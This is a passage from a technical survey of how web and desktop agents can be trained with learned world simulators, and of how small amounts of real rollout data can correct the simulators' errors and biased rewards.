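| One round of real rollouts | 38.7 | 15.1 |
| Two rounds | 38.2 | 17.0 |
| Three rounds | 38.7 | 17.0 |
| Synthetic attempts made without a trained simulator | 39.0 | 18.9 |
| WebEvolver | 42.5 | 22.6 |

Further real rounds stopped helping on WebVoyager, while simulated attempts added about four points. The 10% gain in the paper's abstract is this same difference in relative terms. The difference is 18 tasks, only slightly more than one standard error if the two scores are independent. On Mind2Web-Live, the lead over three real rounds is three tasks. Fang and colleagues averaged two evaluations, which reduces the noise, but the evidence is still weak.

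The simulator helped more when the agent used it during the test to preview the results of possible actions. Looking two steps ahead raised WebVoyager success to 51.4%. But GPT-4o rated the previews, so some of that gain may come from a stronger model choosing the actions.

The simulator improved with each round. GPT-4o rated its predicted pages at 38.8 out of 100 before training, 43.2 after the first round and 51.8 after the second. The data in the second round was both larger in quantity and newer, so the increase does not show that newer data was better. The second simulator scored 72.9 on the first page it predicted, but only about 45 from the third page onward. Most of a seven-step attempt therefore takes place on poorly predicted pages.

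Fang and colleagues argue that unrealistic pages do little harm in training and may even add useful variety. This is plausible for general skills such as using a search box or a sorting menu, but less so when the invented page determines whether an order went through.

### Dyna-Think: one model that acts and predicts

*Dyna-Think* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same real rollouts to train a single model both to act and to predict. The agent describes in its reasoning what it expects an action to do, and training on real outcomes is meant to improve those expectations. The method has no separate simulator and no simulated rollouts. The agent performs desktop tasks, some of them in a browser, so the results are only indirect evidence about web agents.

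The starting agent was a Qwen2.5-32B model trained to imitate shortened reasoning from the larger DeepSeek-R1. The experiment used 116 of its attempts on a working desktop. The agent first trained for two passes on predicting what happened in all 116 attempts, then three passes on the actions in 35 successful ones.

Yu and colleagues tried training the agent to predict the whole next screen as text, only the relevant changes, or a critique. To produce the critiques, GPT-4o compared what the agent expected with what happened and wrote a correction, for example that a folder may have to exist before the agent can copy a file into it.

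The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. The OSWorld test set contained 174 desktop tasks. WindowsAgentArena tests the agent on a different operating system from the one it trained on.

| Training | OSWorld | WindowsAgentArena |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 22.6 | 26.9 |
| Acting only | 23.2 | 28.4 |
| Acting, with extra attempts from a separate simulator | 24.1 | 20.9 |
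| Predicting changes, then acting | 23.2 | – |
| Predicting the next screen, then acting | 25.9 | 34.9 |
| Predicting critiques, then acting | 26.6 | 32.8 |

On OSWorld, the best two versions beat acting-only training by about three points, a modest difference given standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.5. The 6.5-point lead on WindowsAgentArena is more convincing. Predicting the next screen produced that lead without critiques from GPT-4o, so help from a stronger model cannot explain it.

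The separate simulator learned from the same 116 attempts and contributed 59 simulated attempts to the agent's training. The resulting agent did worse on WindowsAgentArena than the starting agent. A simulator trained on so few attempts is probably inaccurate, and practising in it can make the agent worse. Training the agent to predict real outcomes avoids this risk because the training data contains no simulated screens.

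GPT-4o also judged the agent's expectations, rating 38.9% correct for the starting agent, 46.6% after training on actions alone, and 55.7% after training on critiques as well. Better predictions did not always make the agent perform reliably. When Yu and colleagues added 703 more attempts to the prediction stage, the agent solved more tasks at least once in three tries, but its average success rate did not rise substantially.

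### Does the simulator need the current agent's rollouts?

WebWorld, WebEvolver and Dyna-Think differ in too many ways to show what refitting contributes. A better test is to freeze one copy of a simulator and keep training another, as *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) does in ScienceWorld, a text environment for science experiments. The updated simulator predicted 84% to 86% of observations exactly throughout training, while the frozen one's accuracy fell from 81% to 68%. The updated simulator also predicted about three-quarters of the steps that ended an attempt, and the frozen one about half. Missed endings are especially harmful in simulated training because the outcome reward depends on how an attempt ends.

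*ObsSpec* (2026) describes a similar decline in a model that predicts the output of software tools to speed up real rollouts. A copy frozen after 100 training steps was 4.8 percentage points less accurate than the updated model at step 200 and 9.1 points less accurate at step 500.

A decline in the simulator's accuracy can also limit the agent. In *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026), an agent trained on two puzzle games with a frozen simulator was competitive early on but soon stopped improving, while an agent with an updated simulator continued to improve. But freezing the simulator clearly hurt only two of the five Pong agents that Lu and colleagues tested.

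These comparisons do not show whether the simulator needed the current agent's data or just more training. *RIWANav* (2026), a study of city navigation, tests these separately. More training on expert recordings lowered the agent's success rate by 2.1 points compared with freezing the simulator. Training on actions proposed by the improved agent raised it by 4.5 points. Prioritizing unfamiliar actions and poorly predicted outcomes increased that gain to 7.9 points. The experiment used only proposed actions that were consistent with the expert's, paired with recorded outcomes, so it did not test what a simulator learns from an agent's new mistakes.

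The closest evidence for web agents comes from *CoMAP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The agent proposes an action in WebShop, the simulator predicts the result, and the agent may then choose a different action. The shop's actual responses help retrain the simulator over three rounds. *CoMAP* scores only the facts that an action changes, so a simulator gets no credit for copying the rest of the page.

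With a 4-billion-parameter model, the simulator scored 44.2 out of 100 after ordinary fine-tuning and 70.6 after training on the agent's own transitions. The full method, which adds guidance from a second version of the simulator that is given the real next page during training, reached 86.4. In ALFWorld, the text-based household game, freezing the simulator after its initial training lowered the score by 26.9% or 29.1%, depending on model size.

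CoMAP uses its simulator to look one step ahead, which is much easier than simulating an entire attempt. In ScienceWorld, the simulator's score fell from 86 for one-step predictions to 55 after five steps and 32 after ten. Without CoMAP's further training, the score fell from 44 to 8 over the same range, so the training helped at every distance but did not stop errors from accumulating.

Retraining the simulator takes much less compute than building a large one. Liu and colleagues used less than 10 GPU-hours for retraining in their ALFWorld experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, while the main training stage for WebWorld's simulator of the same size took more than 1,500. Neither figure includes collecting real rollouts. CoMAP's initial training also requires returning the environment to an earlier state to compare two actions, which is possible in a sandbox but generally not on a live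 website.

None of these web experiments compares refitting with other uses of the same number of real rollouts. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for robot control in *WoVR*. Each method used 2,500 real trajectories per set of tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised average success from 40.5% to 44.6%. A system that fitted its simulator once, on all 2,500 trajectories, reached 50.9%. WoVR fitted its simulator on 1,500 trajectories, then again on 1,000 from the improved policy, and reached 69.5%. WoVR also used a different simulator design and started many attempts near critical moments, so the second fit explains only part of its lead.

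### Errors that survive a refit

Training the simulator only on successful attempts discards much of the useful data in real rollouts. In the checkout example, an error message would enter the training data only if the agent then filled in the field and completed the order. WebEvolver trained its simulator only on successful attempts, then had the agent use it to practise the tasks on which every real attempt had failed. The training data may have included the relevant pages from other tasks on the same sites, but it did not include the steps where those failed attempts went wrong.

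Dyna-Think's prediction stage also uses unsuccessful attempts. This is sensible, but the paper's main experiment compares prediction targets and does not measure how much these attempts contribute.

An agent's own rollouts correct a simulator's optimistic errors more readily than its pessimistic ones, even if developers keep every attempt. When the simulator wrongly rewards an action, the agent repeats it, and the next real rollouts expose the mistake. But if the simulator wrongly predicts that a shop's discount-code box does nothing, the agent learns to ignore the box, and later rollouts never show that it works. Most versions of Sutton's maze program failed to find the new shortcut for the same reason. A few random or exploratory rollouts, like those in WebWorld's data, could reveal such errors when developers refit the simulator.

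The simulator can also lose a correction after the agent learns from it. Once the agent stops leaving the phone field empty, its new rollouts no longer contain the error message. A simulator trained only on the latest rollouts may forget the message and predict false confirmations again. Keeping older transitions, as Fang and colleagues do, reduces this risk.

Errors can grow if the agent and the simulator learn from each other's output. In WebEvolver, one base model supplies the agent, the simulator and the judge, so all three may be wrong about a website in the same way. If the judge wrongly passes a real attempt, the agent learns bad actions, but the simulator still learns from pages that the website actually returned. In a wrongly passed simulated attempt, the pages may be false too. Training the next simulator on those pages would reinforce the simulator's mistake, and the agent would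 then produce more attempts that seem to confirm it.

WebEvolver avoids the worst of this by training its simulator only on real pages. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) groups it with DreamGym because both simulators develop alongside the agent. But DreamGym's store grows by adding simulated transitions, which contain no new information about real websites. Refitting the simulator on real pages does not fix a faulty judge, but real outcomes can correct the rewards without changing the simulator.

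Websites also change after developers fit the simulator to them. Only 15.7% of the web addresses that Xiao and colleagues took from existing text collections passed their first reachability check, though some of the other sites may have been blocking automated visitors. If a shop adds a step to its checkout, every earlier recording of that checkout becomes misleading. When developers train a simulator on both old and new rollouts, the same click then leads to two different pages in the training data. The older data that protects against forgetting now introduces errors, so developers need to know when they recorded each transition and which ones a redesign has made obsolete.

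*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) proposes a faster way to correct the simulator than retraining. Its system, WorldEvolver, stores real transitions and compares predicted results with observed ones. It uses the differences to revise the information given to the simulator, without changing any model's parameters. This could correct a prediction soon after a site changes, but only once an agent has visited the changed page.

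## How can a few real outcomes correct simulated rewards?

Refitting a simulator improves the pages it predicts, but it is simpler to leave the simulator unchanged and correct only its scores, by grading a few attempts in the real environment and comparing the results. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) developed such a method, WMRL, for agents that write machine-learning code. It graded about 10% of the groups of attempts in the real environment and produced slightly better agents than fully real training, with roughly a third of the compute.

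WMRL relies on its agents producing a finished program, which both the simulator and a real computer can grade. A web agent's simulated attempt is instead a list of commands for pages that may not exist on the real site, so developers need another way to compare simulated and real scores. Each of the obvious ways misses some of the simulator's errors.

### Grading a program without running it

WMRL trains agents on Kaggle competitions, in which entrants train a model on a supplied dataset and submit its predictions. An agent has up to four turns, and in each it writes a complete program and reads what happened when the program ran. The agent's score is the percentile it would have reached on the competition's leaderboard, scaled from 0 to 1. One GPU can generate many programs at once, but each program needs its own sandbox and up to 20 minutes to run, so running the programs takes most of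 the training time.

The simulator reads the task and the program and predicts what will happen when the program runs. It is the same language model that the agent started from, so the agent cannot gain by learning from a stronger model. It uses eight prompts, each of which checks for one kind of problem, such as a missing library, a wrong file name or a poor solution. In one example, a program used the literal text "DATA_DIR" where it needed the path to the data folder, and the simulator correctly predicted a file-not-found error.

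The instructions tell the simulator to pass a program unless it can name a specific line that is certain to fail. This avoids false alarms on working code, but it also skews the simulator's mistakes towards passing broken code, and training exploits those mistakes.

### Removing bias with a curve

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues split the simulated score $\hat r$ of an attempt $\tau$ into three parts:

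$$\hat r(\tau) = r(\tau) + b(\tau) + \xi(\tau)$$

Here $r$ is the real score, $b$ is the bias, or the error that would remain after averaging many of the simulator's grades for the same attempt, and $\xi$ is noise that averages to zero. The advantage subtracts the group's mean score, so a bias shared by the whole group cancels out. Bias affects training only when it differs between attempts at the same task.

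To measure the errors, WMRL uses anchor groups, which both the simulator and the sandbox grade. Each training step uses eight groups of eight attempts, at least one of them an anchor group, which supplies eight pairs of simulated and real scores. WMRL then fits a curve $\hat f$ that predicts the real score from the simulated one:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_j \big(f(\hat r_j) - r_j\big)^2$$

Isotonic regression fits a curve that can have any shape as long as it never falls. Suppose programs with simulated scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have average real scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, with equally many programs at each level. The real average drops between the second and third levels, but the curve can't, so the best fit gives both levels 0.25. Training then rewards programs with simulated scores of 0.4 and 0.6 equally.

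WMRL uses the raw scores until it has 200 pairs, which takes 25 steps with one anchor group per step. It then refits the curve after every 64 new pairs.

### Weighting the two kinds of group

Corrected scores are still noisy, so an anchor group should count for more than a simulated one. WMRL combines them as

$$\hat g = \frac{\rho\, g_E + g_{WM}}{\rho\, N_E + N_{WM}}, \qquad \rho = 1 + \frac{\hat\eta^2}{\hat\eta^2_{\text{cal}}}$$

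The symbols mean the following:

- $g_E$ is the sum of the policy gradients from the $N_E$ anchor groups, calculated with real scores.
- $g_{WM}$ is the sum from the $N_{WM}$ other groups, calculated with corrected simulated scores.
- $\hat\eta^2$ is the current residual, the mean squared difference between corrected and real scores in recent anchor groups.
- $\hat\eta^2_{\text{cal}}$ is the calibration residual, the same quantity measured once at the end of a warm-up phase.

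The formula follows from a standard result in statistics that the least noisy way to combine two independent, unbiased estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. Noise in the scores multiplies the variance of a simulated group's gradient by $1 + c\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $c$ is an unknown constant. WMRL estimates $\sigma^2$ with the current residual and sets $c$ to one divided by the calibration residual.

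With 10 anchor groups and 90 simulated groups, the weights work out like this:

| Current residual divided by calibration residual | $\rho$ | Anchor groups' share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 18% |
| 2 | 3 | 25% |
| 3 | 4 | 31% |
| 10 | 11 | 55% |

The last row applies only to the formula as written. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues capped $\rho$ at 4 in their experiments to keep training stable, so the share could not rise above 31%. They also write that WMRL falls back towards ordinary training on real scores when the simulator is very poor, but the cap limits this because the simulated groups always keep at least 69% of the weight in this example.

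The formula also sets $\rho$ to 2 at calibration, however good the simulator is at that point. To justify this, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues compared the residual with the spread of real scores within a group and found a value of 0.96 in one run, close to the 1 that the rule implies. Giving every attempt its group's average score would produce about the same error. Some of the error may be an offset shared by the whole group, which would not affect the advantages, but the simulator was evidently not very good at telling better attempts from worse ones.

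### An error the curve cannot remove

The curve uses only the simulated score, so it corrects all attempts with the same score in the same way. In the checkout example, attempts that skip the phone field succeed 90% of the time in the simulator and never in the real shop, while attempts that fill it in succeed 60% of the time in both. When half the attempts skip the field, 75% pass in the simulator and 30% succeed in the shop. The curve therefore lowers the score for a pass from 1 to 0.4. After this correction, skipping the field still has a higher average score than filling it in, 0.36 compared with 0.24.

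The correction shrinks the false preference, so the anchor groups can outweigh it more easily. This works because WMRL's advantage subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. With pass-or-fail scores, the division in the GRPO formula given earlier would cancel the correction completely.

Suppose again that there are 10 anchor groups and 90 simulated groups. If $f$ is the fraction of simulated passes that are real successes, skipping the field scores $0.3f$ higher than filling it in under the corrected scores, and 0.6 lower under the real scores. Skipping therefore becomes more common as long as $90 \times 0.3f > 10\rho \times 0.6$. As skipping becomes more common, $f$ falls, and skipping levels off when the two sides are equal. The table assumes that calibration was done when 5% of attempts skipped the field, that the curve always fits the agent's current behaviour,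 and that $\rho$ cannot exceed 4.

| Correction | Skipping levels off at | Real success at that point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Weighting only | 100% | 0% |
| Curve only | 70% | 18% |
| Both | 15% | 51% |

In this example, the two corrections reduce the drop in real success from its starting level of 57% but don't eliminate it. WMRL would probably do somewhat worse than the last row, because it fits the curve to all the pairs collected so far, including those from when a pass was more reliable.

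A simulated pass can be much more reliable for one agent than for another. In a text-adventure game, Huang and colleagues found that only 6 of the 75 simulated passes by a small agent, Qwen3-1.7B, were also passes in the real game, compared with all 200 of GPT-5's. A curve fitted to Qwen3-1.7B's results would lower the score for a pass to 0.08, while one fitted to GPT-5's would leave it at 1. If training substantially improves a weak agent, a curve fitted to old score pairs can therefore make its corrected scores far too low.

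### What the theorems assume

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues prove one theorem for training on simulated scores alone and another for WMRL. The first states that after $T$ steps

$$J^\star - \mathbb{E}[J(\theta_T)] \;\le\; \Big(1 - \frac{\gamma\mu}{4}\Big)^T \Delta_0 \;+\; \frac{32M^2}{\mu}B^2 \;+\; \frac{4L\gamma}{\mu}V_{WM}$$

The left side is the expected gap between the best possible real score and the agent's. On the right, $\Delta_0$ is the initial gap, $\gamma$ is the step size, $B$ is the largest bias of any attempt, and $V_{WM}$ is the variance of a simulated group's gradient. The constants $L$, $\mu$ and $M$ describe how the score and the policy respond to changes in the parameters.

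The first term shrinks towards zero as training continues. A small step size makes the third small. The second depends on neither training length nor step size, so more training does not remove the effect of bias.

In the second theorem, the curve makes the bias term shrink roughly in proportion to $1/T$. The weighting divides the variance term by $1 + V_{WM}/V_E$, where $V_E$ is the variance of an anchor group's gradient. With enough steps, the guarantee approaches the one for training on real scores.

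Both theorems assume that the gradient is large wherever the agent is far from optimal, so that training cannot get stuck at a mediocre policy. Nobody has shown that this assumption holds for language-model agents, and it is probably false. The second theorem also assumes that the bias depends only on the real score and never reverses the order of two real scores. The checkout error violates this assumption because the simulator passes an attempt that skips the field 90% of the time but always fails one that fills it in wrongly, even though both have a real score of 0.

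The proof that the bias vanishes also does not cover the curve WMRL uses. The proof averages the simulated scores at each level of real score and inverts that relation, whereas WMRL predicts real scores directly from simulated ones. Suppose half of all attempts succeed and the simulator misgrades a random 20%. WMRL's curve then maps a simulated pass to 0.8 and a simulated fail to 0.2, so a truly successful attempt receives 0.68 on average, and more anchor groups will not bring this closer to 1. This does little harm in practice, because successful attempts still score higher on average than failed ones.

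### Compute and held-out scores

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues trained two agents, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, on 45 competitions from the MLE-Dojo collection. They tested the agents on 14 other MLE-Dojo competitions and on 60 from a separate benchmark, DSBench. Scores are leaderboard percentiles.

| Training | 4B: GPU-hours | 4B: MLE-Dojo | 4B: DSBench | 9B: GPU-hours | 9B: MLE-Dojo | 9B: DSBench |
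|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.3 | 17.1 | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real execution | 883 | 15.2 | 25.7 | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Simulator only | 269 | 12.9 | 23.1 | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Anchor groups, no correction | – | 13.5 | 25.3 | – | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| Anchor groups, weighting only | – | 14.9 | 26.2 | – | 18.0 | 31.2 |
| Anchor groups, curve only | – | 15.7 | 28.1 | – | 19.4 | 31.7 |
| WMRL (both corrections) | 286 | 16.4 | 28.8 | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

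Mixing in the anchor groups without correcting the simulated scores beat the simulator alone by 0.6 to 2.2 points but fell short of real execution in all four comparisons. Using the same real scores to fit the curve added another 2.2 to 2.8 points. The real outcomes therefore helped at least as much by correcting the other 90% of the scores as by training the agent directly.

The anchor groups also added little compute. WMRL used only 17 more GPU-hours than the simulator alone for the smaller agent and 19 more for the larger one. Running programs must have taken at least 614 of the 883 GPU-hours in the smaller agent's real training, and a tenth of that would be 61, well above the 17 that WMRL added. Perhaps a few programs can run while the GPUs are busy with the rest of the batch.

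WMRL also beat training on real execution, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. The theorems don't predict this, since real scores contain neither the simulator's bias nor its noise. WMRL may have won because a program earns a real score only if it runs and writes a valid submission. When every program in a group crashes, real execution gives them all the same score and the agent learns nothing, while the simulator may still rate some higher than others. The lead could also be partly luck, because each score averages eight attempts per competition, which doesn't remove the variation between training runs.

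### Why a browsing attempt is harder to grade twice

A Kaggle program is self-contained, so the sandbox can run the final version and obtain its true score even if the agent revised it in response to an error message that the simulator invented. But a simulated browsing attempt consists of commands such as "click 1582", each of which responds to a page that the simulator wrote. On the real site, 1582 may be a different button. From the first wrong page onward, the simulated attempt may have little in common with its real counterpart.

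Developers of web agents could still compare simulated and real results in several ways.

| Comparison | Procedure | Left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | Give the simulator a real page and action, and compare its prediction with the page the site returned | How errors build up, and whether the final score is right |
| Replayed actions | Carry out a simulated attempt's commands on the real site | What the agent would have done if it had seen the real pages |
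| Two grades for a real rollout | Have the simulator's judge and a program both grade an attempt on the real site | Errors in simulated pages |
| Separate attempts | Let the agent attempt the same task in the simulator and on the site, and compare success rates | Which simulated attempts had the wrong score |

Single steps are the easiest to compare, because every step of a real rollout, even a failed one, can be checked against the simulator's prediction without resetting the site. But accuracy on single steps is a weak guide to the final score. The WebShop simulator of Li and colleagues predicted 79% of steps exactly. When Huang and colleagues replayed attempts from that simulator in the real shop, the replays succeeded on only 34.5% to 76% of the tasks that an agent could normally solve there, depending on the agent.

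Replaying actions comes closest to what WMRL does, because it produces both a simulated and a real score for the same sequence of commands. It would work in the checkout example. The replay clicks "Place order" with the field empty and the shop returns an error, so the sequence gets a real score of 0 alongside its simulated score of 1.

However, a replay can fail even when the agent behaved sensibly. Suppose the simulator generates a list of search results in which the third product meets every condition, and the agent clicks it. In the real shop the third product is something else, so the replay fails, even though the agent would have chosen correctly from the real list. A curve fitted to many such pairs would lower the scores of good attempts along with bad ones. This problem is smaller where the simulator is more accurate. In the tests by Li and colleagues, replayed actions succeeded 96%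 as often as the agents' ordinary attempts in a text-based household game, and 67% as often in WebShop.

Grading real rollouts twice avoids this problem because there is only one set of pages. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues used this design when they applied WMRL to a robot arm, with a physics simulator serving as the real environment. A learned judge, Robometer, estimated the robot's progress from eight frames of each attempt, and the environment reported whether the attempt had succeeded. The robot succeeded in 37.4% of attempts after imitation, 38.3% after training on the environment's reports alone, 39.2% after training on Robometer's estimates alone, and 41.2% after training on both. Every attempt still had to run in the environment, so the method improved the rewards without reducing the number of real rollouts.

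For a web agent trained on simulated pages, this design would miss the checkout fault. The real site shows an error message and the judge correctly fails the attempt, so its grades look accurate. The simulator shows a false confirmation page, and the same judge passes the attempt.

Separate attempts in each environment test the pages and the judge together, and the agent responds to what it sees. But they produce success rates instead of pairs, and those rates are noisy. With eight attempts, the standard error can be as large as 18 percentage points.

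### Control variates

Statisticians have a standard way to combine a few accurate measurements with many inaccurate ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a simple version for estimating a success rate. Suppose a judge passes 60% of 1,000 attempts. A program and the judge both check a separate random sample of 100 attempts, and the judge passes 58 while the program passes 45. The judge's pass rate in that sample is 13 percentage points too high, so subtracting 13 points from 60% gives an estimated success rate of 47%. The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, provided that both sets of attempts are of the same kind.

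Subtracting 13 points from every reward would not help in training, since a constant offset has no effect on the advantages. The correction has to apply to the gradient. *Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2022) had already used the idea to estimate the value of individual actions, and Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, extended it to policy gradients. For each real rollout they calculate

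$$Z = X_{\text{real}} + c\,(X_{\text{sim}} - \mu_{\text{sim}})$$

$X_{\text{real}}$ combines the rewards with the log-probabilities of the agent's actions, and the ordinary algorithm would use its gradient. $X_{\text{sim}}$ is the same quantity for a matching simulated rollout, and $\mu_{\text{sim}}$ is its average over many other simulated rollouts. The bracket averages to zero, so for any fixed $c$ the expected value of $Z$ equals that of $X_{\text{real}}$, however inaccurate the simulator is.

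The bracket reduces noise by indicating whether the real rollout was lucky. As a simpler example using success rates, suppose ten real attempts succeed 40% of the time, their ten simulated counterparts 70%, and 1,000 further simulated attempts 60%. The ten counterparts did 10 points better than the larger simulated sample, so the real attempts were probably lucky too. With $c = -0.5$, the estimate falls from 40% to 35%. The simulator's general optimism cancels out because it raises both the 70% and the 60%.

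The best value of $c$ is $-\text{Cov}(X_{\text{real}}, X_{\text{sim}})/\text{Var}(X_{\text{sim}})$. It multiplies the variance by $1 - \kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the correlation between matching real and simulated rollouts. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance to 19% of its original value, as much as having about five times as many real rollouts would. A correlation of 0.6 reduces it only to 64%.

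To make the rollouts match, Liu, Neary and colleagues start both from the same state and use the same random numbers to choose actions. For actions from a fixed list, they suggest the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random number to each option's log-probability and picks the option with the highest total. If the agent sees similar situations in the simulator and the real environment, the same random numbers usually lead to the same action. A language model chooses its tokens from a fixed list, so the trick could apply to web agents, although the real and simulated choices would no longer be correlated once the pages differ.

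This approach handles the checkout error better than WMRL. The expected update always points in the direction that increases reward in the real shop, so on average it discourages skipping the field at every stage of training. The disadvantage is that simulated rollouts only reduce noise. If the agent fails every real attempt at a task, successes in the simulator cannot teach it how to complete that task, whereas in WMRL they can.

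Long attempts weaken the correlation. Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, found that simply applying the method to PPO could make updates noisier than using real data alone, in some iterations by a factor of more than 1,000. They made two main changes:

- They restart the matching simulated rollout from a recorded real state at regular intervals, so that it cannot wander far from the real one.
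- They use the simulated data only when its correlation with the real data is clearly different from zero and the correction reduces the variance in the current batch. Otherwise the update uses real data alone.

In a test of the method, a real robot arm had to pick up a cube. After training only in simulation, the arm succeeded in 40% of real attempts. After further training on 320 real attempts, with simulated rollouts to reduce the noise, it succeeded in 91.7%, compared with 55% after training on the same number of real attempts alone. Across three training runs of each kind, the worst run with simulated data beat the best run without it. The restarts can bring back some bias because the matching rollouts then pass through different states from the other simulated rollouts, although the two groups are supposed to have the same average.

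A language model simulator would be easy to restart from any recorded page, since a developer can put that page into its prompt. But a page does not show everything the server has stored, such as an order placed three steps earlier. The outcome reward also comes only at the end of a task, so a segment of a few steps has no score to compare. Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues use critics to estimate the value of unfinished attempts, but group-relative training has no critic.

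Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, bring the same idea to group-relative training of language models. A trusted source and a cheaper "teacher" model both grade a small number of groups, which therefore resemble anchor groups, and the teacher alone grades many others. The update is

$$\hat g = g_n^{f} + a\,(g_n - g_n^{f}) + b\,(g_N^{f} - g_n^{f})$$

Here $g_n$ and $g_n^f$ are the gradients from the $n$ double-graded groups, computed with trusted and teacher scores respectively, and $g_N^f$ is the gradient from the other groups. Setting $a = 1$ gives an unbiased control variate. Frankel and colleagues show that its variance cannot fall below a limit proportional to $1/n$, however much teacher-graded data is added.

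They therefore accept some bias when trusted grades are scarce. With unlimited teacher-graded data, the best setting is

$$a^\star = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the teacher's bias in the gradient and $S/n$ is the lower limit on the variance. If $B^2$ is 0.01 and $S$ is 1, the best $a$ is 0.09 with 10 double-graded groups and 0.91 with 1,000. With few real outcomes it is better to rely mostly on a slightly biased teacher, and with many it is better to correct the bias almost fully.

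Frankel and colleagues grade finished answers, so their method has the same problem with browsing as WMRL does. The last bracket averages to zero only if the double-graded groups and the others come from the same source. If a web agent produced the double-graded attempts on real pages and the rest on simulated ones, $g_N^f$ and $g_n^f$ would differ on average, and the simulator's page errors would enter the update through that bracket, even with $a = 1$.

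## What share of real data works, and when should it be used?

In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) graded about 10% of WMRL's groups by real execution. DynaWeb replaced 50% of its simulated trajectories with demonstrations, and DreamGym's two-stage agents did not encounter real pages until the end. These figures measure different things, and none has been proven safe. The main theory favours raising the share of real data during training. However, its supporting experiments used simulated robots, for which a higher share requires no extra real data, and that is rarely true of web agents.

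### Two errors that depend on the share

In *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lai, Shen and colleagues (2021) asked how the real-data share should change during Dyna-style training. Their theorem covers fitted value iteration, which learns to estimate the total future reward from each state. In each round, the algorithm samples some states, tries every action in each, and adds the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next state. It then fits a new estimate to the best result for each state. The next state comes from the real environment with probability $\beta$ and from a learned model otherwise, so $\beta$ is the real-data share.

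In its simplest form, the theorem limits how far the final policy's value can fall below the best possible value:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; c\,d \;+\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\log\tfrac{NK}{\delta}}\right) \;+\; O\!\left(\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\tfrac{\delta}{8KM}\Big)\right) \;+\; O\!\left(\gamma^{K}V_{\max}\right)$$

This holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The four terms are separate sources of error:

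- $c\,d$ is the error that remains because the algorithm can only represent certain value functions.
- The second term comes from limited data and shrinks as the number of sampled states, $N$, grows.
- The third comes from the learned model. $\sigma$ is the typical size of its mistakes, $M$ is the number of simulated transitions, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The term grows with $M$ because the proof allows for the worst mistake in the sample.
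- The last comes from stopping after $K$ rounds. $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $V_{\max}$ the largest possible value.

The share of real data affects only the data term and the model term. Suppose the agent has collected 5,000 real transitions. A 5% share gives a training set of 100,000 transitions, 95,000 of them simulated, while a 50% share gives only 10,000 in total. The lower share reduces the error from limited data but increases the error from the model, so some total size minimizes the combined error. If that size is 100,000, the best share is 5% when the agent has 5,000 real transitions and 50% when it has 50,000, so real data should gradually replace simulated data as the agent collects more of it.

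This argument treats $\sigma$ as constant. A model refitted on more real data usually improves, and a better model makes a larger training set worthwhile, so the best share may rise more slowly or not at all.

Because the theorem's constants are unknown, it also can't give a specific share of real data, only the direction in which to adjust it. The model term changes little with the amount of simulated data. With $K = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, increasing simulated transitions from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the model term by about 15%, while a hundredfold increase in sampled states cuts the data term by almost 90%.

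Web-agent training violates some of the proof's assumptions. The proof requires similar states to have similar values, but a confirmation page and an error page may differ by only a few words. The proof also assumes an algorithm that learns values, and group-relative training does not learn them.

### MBPO's small fixed share

Lai and colleagues tested their idea on model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *When to Trust Your Model*. The tasks involve making simulated robots walk or hop. A physics program serves as the real environment, and seven small neural networks serve as the learned model. MBPO repeats these steps:

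1. The agent takes one step in the real environment, and MBPO stores the transition.
2. At regular intervals, MBPO refits the networks to all the stored transitions.
3. It picks 400 stored real states and simulates a short branch from each, using the current policy.
4. It updates the policy, typically 20 to 40 times.

According to Lai and colleagues, MBPO fixes the real share at 5% of the transitions in each training batch. The 2019 MBPO paper does not give this figure, and its pseudocode updates the policy on simulated data alone. With one-step branches, MBPO generates 400 simulated transitions for every real one, so real transitions make up about 0.25% of the new data but 5% of each batch.

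On Ant, a four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 real steps to match what a leading algorithm without a learned model achieved in 3 million.

### A scheduler that learns the share

Lai and colleagues then built AutoMBPO, in which a second reinforcement-learning agent, the controller, adjusts MBPO's settings during training. Every 125 real steps (500 for the humanoid robot), the controller receives measurements such as the number of real transitions so far, the model's error on held-out data and the robot's recent scores. It can then multiply the real share by 1.2, divide it by 1.2 or leave it unchanged. Thirteen increases raise the share from 5% to about 53%. The controller also decides whether to refit the model, how many policy updates to make and, on three of the six tasks, the length of the simulated branches. Its reward is the robot's average score compared with that of ordinary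 MBPO after the same amount of real data.

AutoMBPO beat ordinary MBPO on all six tasks, with ten runs per task and p-values between 0.00006 and 0.028. Its controller raised the share of real data over time on every task. When the controller adjusted only that share, with the other settings fixed, it kept much of the benefit on almost every task.

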